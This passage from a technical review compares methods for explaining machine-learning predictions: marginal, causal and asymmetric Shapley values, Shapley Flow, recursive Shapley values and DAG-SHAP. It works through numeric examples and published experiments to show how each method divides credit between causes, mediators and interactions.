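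### Two days at 13 degrees

Heskes and colleagues' main illustration uses data on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They trained a model with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on 80% of the days and tested it on the rest. The features and groups are the same as in Olsen's guide, and they assumed a Gaussian distribution when sampling.

Over the test days, the marginal scores attributed most of the seasonal swing in rentals to temperature, and the scores for the cosine of the year varied little. The causal scores attributed much more of the summer highs and winter lows in rentals to the season, and correspondingly less to temperature.

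The difference is clearest for two days in 2012 that were almost equally warm:

| | 10 October | 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 13 °C | 13.27 °C |
| Predicted rentals | 6,117 | 6,241 |
| Compared with the time of year | cool, with few rentals | warm, with many rentals |

The marginal scores are similar for both days and give almost all the credit to temperature. The asymmetric scores give most of the credit to the season. The causal scores give credit to both features and differ between the two days.

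The two-feature example shows where this difference comes from. The causal rule compares 13 degrees with temperatures from the whole year when temperature is fixed first, and with what is normal for the season when the season is fixed first. The second comparison lowers the score of temperature in October and raises it in December. The causal score averages the two comparisons.

Heskes and colleagues draw on psychology to argue that this is the better explanation. In Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's norm theory, people explain an event by contrasting it with a more normal alternative, and what counts as normal depends on the context. The context here includes the time of year, which the marginal scores don't reflect. Heskes and colleagues concede that other theories support the asymmetric scores for events that unfold over time, because people then tend to credit the root cause.

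The study shows that the scores behave on real data as the formulas imply, but it cannot show that they are correct, because nobody knows the true effects in these data or how the XGBoost model would respond to an actual change of season. Jullum and colleagues repeated the comparison and again found that marginal scores gave more credit to temperature and asymmetric scores gave more to the season. But their plots leave out the ordinary causal scores, which Heskes and colleagues recommend because they strike a balance between marginal and asymmetric scores.

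Encoding the season as a cosine and a sine also causes a problem. Both are computed from the date, and together they identify a point on a circle. If the software fixes the cosine at its value for 1 January, when the sine is 0, and draws the sine independently, it can produce the sine of a day in April, a combination that no date has. shapr can score a group of features as one feature, which would keep the cosine and sine together.

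The choice of rule matters less when the features are weakly related. Heskes and colleagues also trained a small neural network to recognize dementia or mild cognitive impairment from seven features, including age, a genetic risk factor and several biological markers. They placed the biological markers after the personal characteristics in the causal order. The marginal and causal scores were quite similar because the dependencies among the features were weak.

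When the dependencies are strong, the results depend on the order the analyst chooses. *Socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19* (2022) applies causal Shapley values to the spread of the disease in the United States. It describes its causal analysis as "somewhat subjective" for this reason and likens the chosen order to a prior belief. Bucur, in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, notes that the study used three plausible orders. This is sensible, because a score that changes little across all three depends less on any one of them.

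### Whether the explanations help people

The case for causal Shapley values rests partly on the claim that they fit how people think about causes. Heskes and colleagues did not test this claim and called for user studies. The paper's reviewers were divided. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) records an "intensive discussion" in which some were enthusiastic about the paper.

The most relevant later experiment, in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight kinds of Shapley explanation. It left out causal values because these need generative models or assumptions that often do not suit systems that must respond within milliseconds. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases in all. For each case, they saw the model's risk score, usually with one of the eight explanations, then decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence.

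None of the explanations made decisions reliably more accurate than showing no explanation, but three of them made people more confident, raising the odds of a higher confidence rating by roughly 50% to 60%. These three included conditional Shapley values, the method in the study most similar to causal Shapley values. Marginal Shapley values had no clear effect on confidence.

We can conclude little from these results about causal values themselves, which might do better because they can distinguish a cool October day from a warm December one. But the results do matter for testing causal values. Finding an explanation natural may only make participants more confident, so a useful study would have to check whether they predict the model's behavior, or make decisions, more accurately.

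## Why scores that must add up cannot show each feature's full effect

In the two-feature example, moving X1 from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 2.6, and so does moving X2 from 0 to 1.3. These effects sum to 5.2, but the prediction exceeds the baseline by only 3.6. The extra 1.6 is the indirect effect of X1 through the mediator X2. The sum counts it twice, once in each feature's total effect.

Both total effects are correct. They overlap because moving X1 to 1 raises X2 by 0.8, which is part of the 1.3 that someone would have to add to X2 directly if X1 did not move. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to 3.6, so with one score per feature, at least one feature must get a score below its total effect.

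The overlap grows in longer chains. Suppose ten features form a chain in which each copies the one before it, the model outputs the last, and all ten change from 0 to 1. Each feature has a total effect of 1, so the total effects sum to 10, but the scores have to sum to the change in the output, which is 1.

### Who gives up the surplus

Let w be the share of the 1.6 that X1 keeps. The scores are then

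φ1 = 1 + 1.6·w
φ2 = 2.6 − 1.6·w

and they add up to 3.6 whatever w is. Three of the rules differ only in their choice of w:

| | Share w kept by X1 | X1 | X2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Causal | ½ | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Asymmetric causal | 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 3.6 |
| True total effects | | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.2 |

With the causal value function, w is also the weight on the order in which X1 comes first. The usual Shapley formula gives both orders a weight of ½, but efficiency does not require equal weights. In any single order, the contributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline, so every weighted average of orders does too. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) presents this as a general result about cooperative games. Efficiency therefore does not determine which feature's score should be reduced by the surplus.

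In this example, the scores are the direct effects of the two inputs when w = 0. When w = 1, they are the effects of the two independent sources of variation, X1 and the noise U, because X2's score is only the 1 that U contributes. When w = ½, X1's score of 1.8 is neither its direct nor its total effect. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) objects that scores on features always ignore or divide either the direct or the indirect effects.

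Dividing the credit also makes a feature's score depend on which other features are in the data. In Basu's lung cancer example, the causal rule divides the credit between smoking and the gene that influences it. If the analyst adds the parents' genes as a feature, the scores of smoking and the gene change because three features now share the same total. If each feature perfectly copied the one before, each share would fall from ½ to ⅓, even though the model and the gene's effect would be the same.

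### What a reader cannot recover from the scores

Suppose an explanation lists a score of 2.6 for X1 and 1 for X2 without stating which attribution rule was used. If the scores are asymmetric, they fit the model x1 + 2·x2, in which the direct effect is 1 for X1 and 2.6 for X2. If they are marginal, they fit the model 2.6·x1 + 0.77·x2, in which the direct effect is 2.6 for X1 and 1 for X2. A reader who guesses the wrong rule will swap the two direct effects.

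Naming the rule does not solve the problem. Under the causal rule, X1 has a score of 1.8 in all three of these models:

| Model | Direct effect of X1 | Indirect effect of X1 | Total effect of X1 | Causal score of X1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8·x1 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| x1 + 2·x2 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 4.5·x2 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

The first model uses only X1, and the last does not use it. X1's total effect is twice as large in the last model as in the first. Splitting causal Shapley values into direct and indirect parts would distinguish these models, but would still show only half of each indirect effect.

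### Asymmetric Shapley values

The rule that gives the whole surplus to the source comes from Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. They object to the symmetry property, which forces features with identical information to share credit equally. They argue that if one feature is known to determine another, an analyst might want to give all the credit to the cause. In the AND example, where X2 copies X1, X2 would then score zero.

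Their definition replaces the equal weighting of orders with weights chosen by the analyst:

φi = Σ w(π) · [ v(i and the features before it) − v(the features before i) ]

The sum runs over all orders π, and the weights w(π) add up to one. These scores satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null player property, but not symmetry unless all the weights are equal.

Frye and colleagues describe two ways to choose the weights. The "distal" approach, which favors root causes, uses only orders in which known causes come before their effects. The "proximate" approach uses only orders in which effects come before their causes. Neither approach requires a complete causal graph. Knowing that one feature causes another is enough to exclude some orders, and a fully known graph may leave only one.

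The value function is the conditional one. In the two-feature example, the distal scores are still 2.6 and 1, because observing X1 and setting it give the same result. But the proximate scores are 3.64 for X2 and −0.04 for X1. The proximate score of X1 measures how far X1 is from 1.04, its expected value given X2, rather than X1's direct effect, which is 1.

The distal scores can also reflect correlations if the causal order is incomplete. In *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) show that in a linear model with one gene and one mediator, the gene's asymmetric score equals its total effect. They also derive formulas for a third feature whose place in the order is unknown. In the two-feature example, suppose X1 and X2 both affect a feature C that the model ignores. Suppose also that C has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them and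 equals 1 in the case being explained. If the analyst doesn't know where C belongs in the order, X1's score falls from 2.6 to about 2.1, and C gets about 0.5 even though it has no effect on the prediction.

The distal approach handles redundant features better. Kumar and colleagues point out that a copy of an earlier feature scores zero and leaves the other scores unchanged. Recording the temperature twice lowered X1's conditional score, but its asymmetric score stays at 2.6 because X1 still comes first in every order.

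Martin and Haufe note a further difficulty when the outcome causes the features. Suppose a disease raises a blood marker, which in turn causes a symptom. The marker comes first in the order, and once it is known, the symptom adds no information about the disease, so the symptom scores zero. If the symptom instead caused the marker, which in turn caused the disease, the symptom would come first and get credit for everything it reveals about the disease.

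### What the experiments found

Frye and colleagues tested asymmetric values in four applications, mostly using scores averaged over the data. These averages divide up a model's accuracy, which they define as the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

The first application used a neural network that predicts income from US census records. It kept only the orders that place age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, or one in 495 of all possible orders. Sex had a relatively small conditional score but the largest asymmetric score, equivalent to about 3 percentage points of accuracy. Sex predicts marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, and the asymmetric score credits sex with what it reveals about them. Some of that credit may not reflect a causal effect, since the relationship field has values such as "husband" that indicate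 a person's sex.

The second application used simulated college admissions. In one dataset, women applied more often to the more competitive department, and gender had no other effect on admission. In the other, men were also more likely to have a referral, but the data did not record referrals. The university admitted 62% of men and 38% of women in the first dataset, and 64% and 36% in the second. (The admission formula in the paper's appendix would instead favor women in the first dataset, apparently because of a sign error.) To test whether gender mattered beyond the choice of department, Frye and colleagues used a version of the proximate approach that put department before gender. Gender scored about zero in the first dataset and clearly above zero in the second, where the model could use it as a stand-in for the missing referrals.

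This is the most convincing of the four tests because the correct answer was known. It shows that the method can detect whether gender adds anything once department is known, but the score does not measure the size of a direct effect, as the −0.04 for X1 shows.

In the third application, a neural network recognized epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. When the steps were ordered by time, the asymmetric scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while the ordinary scores stayed within a factor of ten throughout. However, the ordinary scores used the marginal value function and the asymmetric scores used the conditional one, so the two methods differed in more than the order of the features.

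The fourth application used the same recordings to test whether asymmetric scores can help choose features. Frye and colleagues trained a separate model on the first t steps for each t, and each model's accuracy closely matched the sum of the first t asymmetric scores. An analyst could therefore use the scores to estimate, without retraining, how much accuracy would be lost by dropping later steps. The match confirms that the scores measure the information each step adds to the earlier ones, but it does not show that one voltage reading causes the next.

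Wang and colleagues compared scores with known effects, using linear models on simulated data and on a health survey of 9,932 people. They measured each feature's direct effect and the full change in the prediction after an intervention on it. On the health data the average errors were:

| | Error on the direct effect | Error on the full change |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0.8 |
| Conditional | 1.3 | 0.9 |
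| Asymmetric | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The asymmetric scores came closest to the full change but still missed it, because a mediator's score leaves out any effect already credited to its causes. In one case, a person's serum protein level had an asymmetric score of zero, although changing it would have changed the prediction. Wang and colleagues avoid the conflict by scoring the arrows of the causal graph instead of the features.

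### A causal link of zero strength

Asymmetric scores can also change abruptly when an analyst adds a causal link that has no effect. Heskes and colleagues show this with XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The inputs are independent and each equals 1 half the time, so the average output is ½. Suppose the actual output is 1.

Fixing either input alone leaves the expected output at ½, because the other input is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Fixing the other input as well raises it to 1. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so each has an ordinary Shapley value of ¼.

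Now suppose the analyst adds an arrow from X1 to X2 with a strength of zero. The data and the model stay the same, but the asymmetric rule allows only the order with X1 first, so it gives X1 a score of 0 and X2 a score of ½. The marginal, conditional and causal scores all stay at ¼.

Heskes and colleagues also examined weaker links between the inputs. Let ε be the strength of the dependence, so that the inputs are equal with probability ½(1 + ε). When both inputs are 0 and X1 causes X2, the causal scores are −¼ for X1 and ε/2 − ¼ for X2, which become equal as ε approaches zero. The asymmetric scores are 0 and ε/2 − ½, which stay far apart even as ε approaches zero and change abruptly when the analyst removes the arrow. The same jump appeared in neural networks trained on simulated data.

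The jump occurs only when the inputs interact. In a linear model, the asymmetric score of X1 is its direct effect plus its indirect effect, and the indirect effect shrinks to zero along with the link. With XOR, all of the credit depends on the combination of inputs and goes to whichever input comes second. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, raise the general objection that the asymmetric rule always places a cause before its effects, so the cause never gets credit for its interactions with them.

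The order is arguably meaningful when the inputs arrive one after another, because the output is still uncertain after the first input and the second determines it. Heskes and colleagues accept asymmetric scores for such cases, but consider symmetric causal scores less sensitive to errors in the causal graph. An analyst who is unsure whether a weak causal link exists has good reason to prefer symmetric scores.

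### Whether scores should add up

Il Idrissi and colleagues regard efficiency as the critical property for explaining a model, because it ties the scores to the quantity being explained. Without it, there is no fixed total to compare a score of 1.8 with. They consider the other Shapley axioms much less relevant to machine learning. Van de Wiel and colleagues also value scores that add up, because they can use them to divide a model's predictive performance among patients' genes, disease stage and other characteristics, as they do for 845 people with colorectal cancer.

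Sun and colleagues defend efficiency with the example of a model that predicts the risk of a heart attack. One person has a body mass index of 30 and sleeps 5 hours, compared with a baseline of 25 and 7 hours. If each extra unit of body mass index adds 1 percentage point on average and each lost hour of sleep adds 2, the average effects sum to 9 points. But the model's prediction for this person might rise by 11 points, because the two risks reinforce each other. Sun and colleagues argue that an explanation should divide all 11 points, for example into 6.5 for body mass index and 4.5 for sleep.

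This is a good argument against using population averages to explain one person's prediction, but it does not show that the scores have to add up. The effects defined earlier also apply to individual cases. If body mass alone raised this person's risk by 5 points and lack of sleep alone raised it by 4, an explanation could list those two effects and a separate interaction of 2 points. Dividing the 2 points between the features hides that this part of the increase comes only from their combination.

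*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) warns that requiring scores to add up (efficiency) may distort importance when variables are correlated or interact. The requirement causes little trouble when features neither affect one another nor interact, because their total effects already add up.

The alternative is to report the effects separately. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) does this for the effect of race on mortgage denials in US lending data. It reports a direct effect of 1.9 percentage points and an indirect effect of 6.1 points through features such as debt and credit score. The SHAP score for race was 0.8 points, but it comes from a classifier trained for the comparison, so the gap between 0.8 and 1.9 may partly reflect the classifier. Even so, no single score for race could have shown that most of the disparity occurs through other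 features.

In the two-feature example, reporting direct and indirect effects separately would give X1 a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 1.6, and X2 a direct effect of 2.6. The direct effects still add up to 3.6, and the indirect effect doesn't have to fit into that sum. This makes the explanation longer and requires a causal graph. When inputs interact, as in the AND example, the analyst also has to choose between definitions of these effects.

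## Attributing a prediction to the links between features

In the two-feature example, the 1.6 that passes from X1 through X2 to the prediction could be attributed to either feature. A method that scores features has to divide this amount between them or assign it all to one. Shapley Flow, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, scores the arrows of the causal graph instead, so the arrow from X1 to X2 and the arrow from X2 to the prediction can each receive the full 1.6.

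Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The data include the season, the rain, whether a sprinkler is on and whether the pavement is wet, but the model uses only the sprinkler and the wetness. Marginal Shapley values give the season no credit, while asymmetric Shapley values give it all the credit. Scores on arrows can separate the season's effect through the sprinkler from the sprinkler's effect on the prediction.

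### How Shapley Flow scores an arrow

Shapley Flow compares the actual case with a reference case. Each arrow passes the current value of one variable to the next. If an arrow is removed, the receiving variable keeps using the sender's reference value. In the bicycle data, removing the arrow from season to temperature keeps the temperature at its winter level when the season changes from winter to summer. Removing an arrow that leads straight into the model works as it does under the marginal rule, which also gives the model a reference value for one input.

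One could remove the arrows one at a time and record how much the prediction changes. This fails for a model that outputs 1 if either of two inputs is 1. When both inputs go from 0 to 1, removing either arrow leaves the output at 1, so both arrows would score zero. Shapley Flow therefore starts with every arrow removed and restores them in sequence:

1. Take a variable that nothing else in the graph causes, and set it to its actual value.
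2. Send this value along one of its arrows and update the variable at the other end. Send the updated value on from there, until it reaches the prediction.
3. Credit the change in the prediction to every arrow on the route.
4. Go back to the last variable on the route that has another arrow to follow, and continue until the actual values have travelled along every route.

Computer scientists call this a depth-first search because it follows each value all the way to the prediction before starting on the next. The final scores are averages over all the orders in which the search could follow the arrows, or over a random sample of orders if there are too many.

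The graph also needs a place for whatever a feature's causes do not determine. Wang and colleagues give each feature a noise variable for this purpose, with an arrow into the feature. In the two-feature example, the noise variable of X2 is U. With X1 = 0 and U = 0 as the reference case, the reference prediction is 0, and one run of the search goes as follows:

| Route | Prediction before | Prediction after | Credit |
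|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → prediction | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X1 → X2 → prediction | 1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| U → X2 → prediction | 2.6 | 3.6 | 1 |

X2 rises from 0 to 0.8 on the second route and then to 1.3 on the third. The model is linear, so any other order gives the same credit. The arrow from X2 to the prediction lies on two routes, so its credit is 1.6 + 1 = 2.6.

These numbers match the direct and indirect effects calculated earlier.

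### The same total across every cut

The previous section showed that the total effects of X1 and X2 add up to 5.2, while the prediction exceeds the baseline by only 3.6. Shapley Flow applies the efficiency requirement to cuts through the graph instead of to the list of features. A cut divides the variables into two groups, with the original causes in one and the prediction in the other. The scores of the arrows that cross from the first group to the second must add up to 3.6.

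A cut just before the prediction crosses the arrows from X1 and X2 to the prediction, whose scores of 1 and 2.6 are the marginal Shapley values. A cut just before X2 crosses three arrows: from X1 to the prediction (1), from X1 to X2 (1.6) and from U to X2 (1). Adding these scores by origin gives 2.6 for X1 and 1 for U, which are the asymmetric scores of X1 and X2. The marginal and asymmetric rules therefore measure the same flow at different cuts. The causal Shapley values of 1.8 and 1.8 do not match any cut, because they divide the 1.6 between the two features.

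In this example, the values on the arrows leaving each feature add up to its total effect, which is 2.6 for both X1 and X2. The 1.6 counts towards both totals because it passes along the arrow from X1 to X2 and then the arrow from X2 to the prediction. No cut crosses both arrows, so the 1.6 is not counted twice in any cut.

A cut also marks where the "model" begins. An analyst can treat everything beyond it as a single black box, or draw part of the model as further variables and arrows. Wang and colleagues require an arrow's score to stay the same whichever cut the analyst chooses, which they call boundary consistency. Otherwise the score for season could change just because the analyst added detail about how the model processes temperature. They prove that Shapley Flow is the only method that satisfies boundary consistency along with versions of efficiency, linearity and the null player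 property for arrows.

The depth-first order makes this possible. Once a value enters the black box, its whole effect reaches the prediction before another value moves, so the steps inside the box do not affect the credit outside it.

### Interactions between routes

In the AND example, where X2 copies X1, the search can follow X1's two arrows in either order. If the direct arrow comes first, the model receives X1 = 1 and X2 = 0, and the output stays at 0 until the mediated route raises it to 1, so the mediated route gets all the credit. In the reverse order, the direct arrow gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each route a credit of ½.

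The natural direct and indirect effects are both zero here, and the whole change is mediated interaction. Shapley Flow divides this interaction equally. For one feature and one mediator without noise of its own, the same calculation gives

direct route = natural direct effect + ½ · mediated interaction
mediated route = natural indirect effect + ½ · mediated interaction

Requiring the scores to add up therefore still loses information when inputs interact. The model ½·x1 + ½·x2 has no interaction, and its direct and indirect effects are ½ each. Its arrows get the same scores as the AND model's, so someone who sees only the scores cannot tell the two models apart.

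This also limits what we can learn from the scores about broken links. Wang and colleagues recommend arrow scores partly because causal links can change or break over time, and a score can help users reason about the consequences. In the two-feature example, the arrow's score equals the loss from breaking it. If the arrow from X1 to X2 breaks, X2 falls to 0.5 and the prediction falls from 3.6 to 2, a loss of 1.6. In the AND example, each route's score is ½, but breaking either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. If the model instead outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, the scores are again ½ each, but breaking either route alone changes nothing.

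### Tests on linear models and a nutrition survey

Wang and colleagues included Shapley Flow in the comparison on linear models from the previous section. The health survey there was the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, with 18 measurements per person, and the simulated data came from a random causal graph with ten variables. On each dataset they averaged the errors over 1,000 test cases. The results for the random graph were:

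| | Error on the direct effect | Error on the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1.1 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0 | 0 |

Shapley Flow also made no errors on the survey data. The paper labels the last column "indirect", but defines its correct answers as the change in the output when an intervention changes the feature, which is the total effect. For X1 in the two-feature example, this would be 2.6, whereas the indirect effect is 1.6. The true indirect effect is the difference between the two columns' correct answers, so Shapley Flow also gets that right.

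The zeros follow from algebra, since credit in a linear model is the same in every order. They show that the software works on a graph whose arrows are known.

For a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues trained a model of 100 decision trees to predict the risk of death from the survey data. They explained one 40-year-old's prediction by comparison with a 35-year-old. Positive scores mean a higher risk:

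| | Actual value | Reference value | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 40 | 35 | 0.1 | −0.26 | 0.16 |
| Serum magnesium | 1.19 | 1.37 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Serum protein | 6.5 | 7.6 | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0 |

Shapley Flow shows that age also acts through blood pressure, which helps to explain why its asymmetric score is higher than its marginal score.

Age's conditional score has the opposite sign, as if being older protected this person, although older people in the survey died sooner. This comes from the orders that fix magnesium before age. People with this magnesium level are on average older than 40, so fixing magnesium raises the expected age above 40, and the predicted risk rises with it. Fixing age at 40 then lowers the predicted risk, and this decrease is attributed to age. The earlier increase gives magnesium a high score, although magnesium is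 not a cause of age in the graph.

The error can also go the other way. Wang and colleagues compared a 51-year-old with 100 reference people whose average age was 50. The marginal and asymmetric scores for age were −0.07 and −0.08, but the conditional score was 0.23. This person had a systolic blood pressure of 118, which is typical of someone younger. When the blood pressure was fixed first, the expected age fell, so fixing the age at 51 then raised it.

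Scores on arrows can also reveal effects that cancel. In US census data on 32,561 people, one person's age had a score close to zero under all three feature-based rules, but Shapley Flow showed that age raised the predicted income along some arrows and lowered it along others. Averaged over 1,000 people, the direct and indirect effects of age also had opposite signs, as did those of sex.

These explanations depend on the graph. Wang and colleagues say they drew the one for the nutrition survey from their limited understanding, and they call it an oversimplification. It includes unmeasured variables such as "blood protein", which they placed above serum protein and serum albumin to group related measurements. As a result, serum protein has an asymmetric score of zero, and blood protein gets the credit (−0.08).

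The strengths of the arrows come from models that predict each feature from its assumed causes. For example, the arrow from race to magnesium reflects an average difference of 0.07 milliequivalents per liter between Black and White people in the survey. If some other variable produces this difference, Shapley Flow still treats it as an effect of race.

### Recursive Shapley values

*Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models* (Singal, Michailidis and Ng, 2021) proposed another way to score arrows, called recursive Shapley values. The method works from the top of the graph downwards. It first divides the change in the prediction among the variables that nothing else causes. It then divides each variable's credit among its outgoing arrows, based on how much credit the variable would have received if only some of those arrows had passed on its new value.

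Singal and Michailidis (2024), in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*, extend the method to graphs with noise and prove that it is the only one that meets four conditions. The credit that enters a variable must equal the credit that leaves it, arrows that play equivalent roles must get the same score, an arrow that makes no difference must get a score of zero, and the scores must be linear. For linear models, the scores equal the products of coefficients from path analysis.

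The AND example is one of their illustrations, and each route again gets ½. They explain the direct arrow's score as the average of two comparisons, one with the mediated route inactive and one with it active. The natural direct effect uses only the first comparison. For Pearl's school program, which raised the pass rate by 46 points, averaging gives the direct route 37.25 points and the homework route 8.75. The natural direct and indirect effects were 32 and 3.5 points, so each route receives half of the remaining 10.5.

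Singal and Michailidis also compare the method with path-specific effects in an invented model of income. Changing two sensitive attributes, race and sex, raises the probability of a high income from 0.46 to 0.89 for 40-year-olds. The recursive scores add up to this difference of 0.43. Race receives 0.23, of which 0.20 is direct, and sex receives 0.20, of which 0.19 is direct. The path-specific effects add up to 0.54. The probability rises more slowly as it approaches 1, so each change has a larger effect on its own than after the other.

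Recursive Shapley values treat noise differently from Shapley Flow. They average over the noise, or hold it at the values inferred for a particular individual, and divide only the change that the original causes produce. In the two-feature example, they give 1 to the direct route and 1.6 to the mediated route, but leave out the 1 that comes from U unless the analyst includes U among the causes to score.

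Exact calculation becomes slow in large graphs because the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of arrows. It took about ten minutes for the income model, which has only seven variables. Singal and Michailidis therefore also provide a sampling method, but it took around seven hours for one arrow in a graph with five layers of seven variables.

### DAG-SHAP

Sun and colleagues published a third method in June 2026, called DAG-SHAP after "directed acyclic graph", a causal graph without loops. It scores each arrow, then adds up the scores of the arrows leaving a feature to get that feature's score. Unlike Shapley Flow's feature scores, these add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

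DAG-SHAP fixes the arrows one at a time. Fixing an arrow sets the value it carries to the actual value of the feature it leaves, while that feature's other arrows keep carrying its current value. DAG-SHAP credits each change in the expected prediction to the arrow just fixed and averages over all allowed orders. An order is allowed if each arrow comes after all the arrows into the feature it leaves. With two features, there are three allowed orders, because the arrow from X2 to the prediction must come after the arrow from X1 to X2.

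In the two-feature example, fixing the arrow from X1 to the prediction adds 1. Fixing the arrow from X1 to X2 raises the average of X2 to 0.8 and adds 1.6. Fixing the arrow from X2 to the prediction then raises X2 from 0.8 to 1.3 and adds 1. X1 therefore scores 2.6, the sum of its two arrows, and X2 scores 1, the same as their asymmetric Shapley values. This match holds for every linear model with a complete causal graph.

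DAG-SHAP still separates X1's direct effect of 1 from its indirect effect of 1.6. But it gives the arrow from X2 to the prediction a score of 1, while Shapley Flow gives it 2.6, which is X2's true direct effect. Sun and colleagues brought back the problem from the previous section by making the feature scores add up, so the 1.6 credited to X1's indirect effect is subtracted from X2's score.

DAG-SHAP differs from asymmetric values when inputs interact. Sun and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies X1 by X2, where X2 is X1 times a random number between 0 and 1. In the case being explained, both features are 1, and the reference value of X1 is 0. The asymmetric rule always fixes X1 first, which raises the expected prediction to ½, so each feature scores ½. DAG-SHAP can fix the arrow from X1 to the prediction after the other two arrows, so X1 also gets credit for its interaction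 with X2. X1 then scores ⅔ and X2 scores ⅓.

### Does Shapley Flow ignore a mediator's own variation?

Sun and colleagues object that Shapley Flow lets only variables without incoming arrows contribute anything new, so a mediator only passes on what it receives. In the two-feature example, part of X2 does not come from X1, and they argue that Shapley Flow cannot credit that part properly.

The noise variables resolve this objection. U has no incoming arrows, and its arrow into X2 carries the missing part, which has a score of 1. Wang and colleagues added such a variable to each feature in their experiments, and their uniqueness proof also relies on these variables. The objection is stronger against the original version of recursive Shapley values, which had no noise.

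The noise variables do create practical work, because their values have to be estimated. For a numerical feature, Wang and colleagues use the difference between the feature's actual value and the value predicted from its causes. A categorical feature has no such difference. Suppose a feature's causes imply a 30% chance that it is 0 for a particular person, and it is 0. Its noise could then be any number between 0 and 0.3, so the software draws several numbers from this range and averages the resulting scores. DAG-SHAP only has to draw each feature from its distribution given its causes, which is an advantage when the noise is hard to estimate.

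Sun and colleagues also object that Shapley Flow's feature scores do not add up to the change in the prediction. They are right, as the total of 5.2 shows, but this is why the method can report the full effect of both X1 and X2.

### How the number of arrows affects the credit

DAG-SHAP divides the AND example differently from the other two methods. With 0 as the reference value, the three allowed orders give:

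| Order of the arrows | Credit for X1 → prediction | Credit for X1 → X2 | Credit for X2 → prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → X2, X1 → prediction, X2 → prediction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 → X2, X2 → prediction, X1 → prediction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 → prediction, X1 → X2, X2 → prediction | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ⅔ | ⅓ | 0 |

The direct route gets ⅔ and the mediated route gets ⅓, although the model treats its two inputs the same way. The arrow from X2 to the prediction never changes the output, because X2 already has its actual value when the method fixes this arrow. But the arrow's place in the order still affects the average. When X1 → X2 comes first, the arrow from X2 to the prediction can come before or after X1's direct arrow, so two orders favor the direct route and only one favors the mediated route.

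The split therefore depends on how many intermediate features the analyst includes in the graph. Suppose X2 reaches the model through a third feature, X3, that copies it, so that the route has three arrows instead of two. Four orders are now allowed, and X1's direct arrow comes first in only one of them. The direct route's share rises to ¾ and the mediated route's falls to ¼, although the relation between X1 and the output has not changed.

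Boundary consistency rules out this kind of change. Shapley Flow gives each route ½ in both graphs, because its search follows the whole mediated route before following the direct arrow. An extra copy can still change the attributions if it creates another route. For example, if the model outputs 1 only when X1 and two separate copies of X1 are all 1, Shapley Flow gives each of the three routes ⅓.

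| | Direct route | Mediated route | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural effects | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley Flow | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Recursive Shapley values | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| DAG-SHAP | ⅔ | ⅓ | 0 |
| DAG-SHAP with one more copy on the mediated route | ¾ | ¼ | 0 |

### An example with two baselines

To show that fixing arrows is better than fixing features, Sun and colleagues use a model that outputs the larger of X1 and X2. X1 is a random number between 0 and 1, and X2 is X1 plus another random number between 0 and 1. They explain the case where X1 is 1 and X2 is 2, so the prediction is 2.

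In the DAG-SHAP paper's calculation, causal Shapley values give 3/4 to X1 and 5/4 to X2, while DAG-SHAP gives 3/2 to X1 and 1/2 to X2. The paper argues that X1 should get the higher score because it affects the prediction both directly and through X2.

The calculation mixes two baselines. It starts from a prediction of 0, which is correct if X1 and the added random number both have a reference value of 0. But after the first step, it averages over the random values of everything not yet fixed. For example, setting X1 to 1 gives an expected prediction of 3/2, because X2 then averages 3/2. If the added number had stayed at its reference value of 0, X2 and the prediction would both have been 1. This switch from a fixed baseline to an average gives extra credit to whichever arrow or feature comes first. In DAG-SHAP this always favors X1, because the arrow from X2 to the prediction can never come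 first.

With the same baseline throughout, DAG-SHAP gives the two features equal scores:

| Baseline | Causal: X1 | Causal: X2 | DAG-SHAP: X1 | DAG-SHAP: X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | ¾ | 5/4 | 3/2 | ½ |
| Average prediction, which is 1 | ¼ | ¾ | ½ | ½ |
| X1 and the added number both 0 | ½ | 3/2 | 1 | 1 |

Sun and colleagues use the average prediction as the baseline for their method elsewhere in the paper. The tie makes sense, because X2 is never smaller than X1 in the data, so the prediction always equals X1 plus the added number. X1 and the added number are both at the top of the same range, so they contribute equally. DAG-SHAP gives X1 more credit than causal Shapley values do, which supports the point that fixing X2 as a whole mixes its own variation with the variation that comes from X1. But the example does not show that X1 should get more credit than X2.

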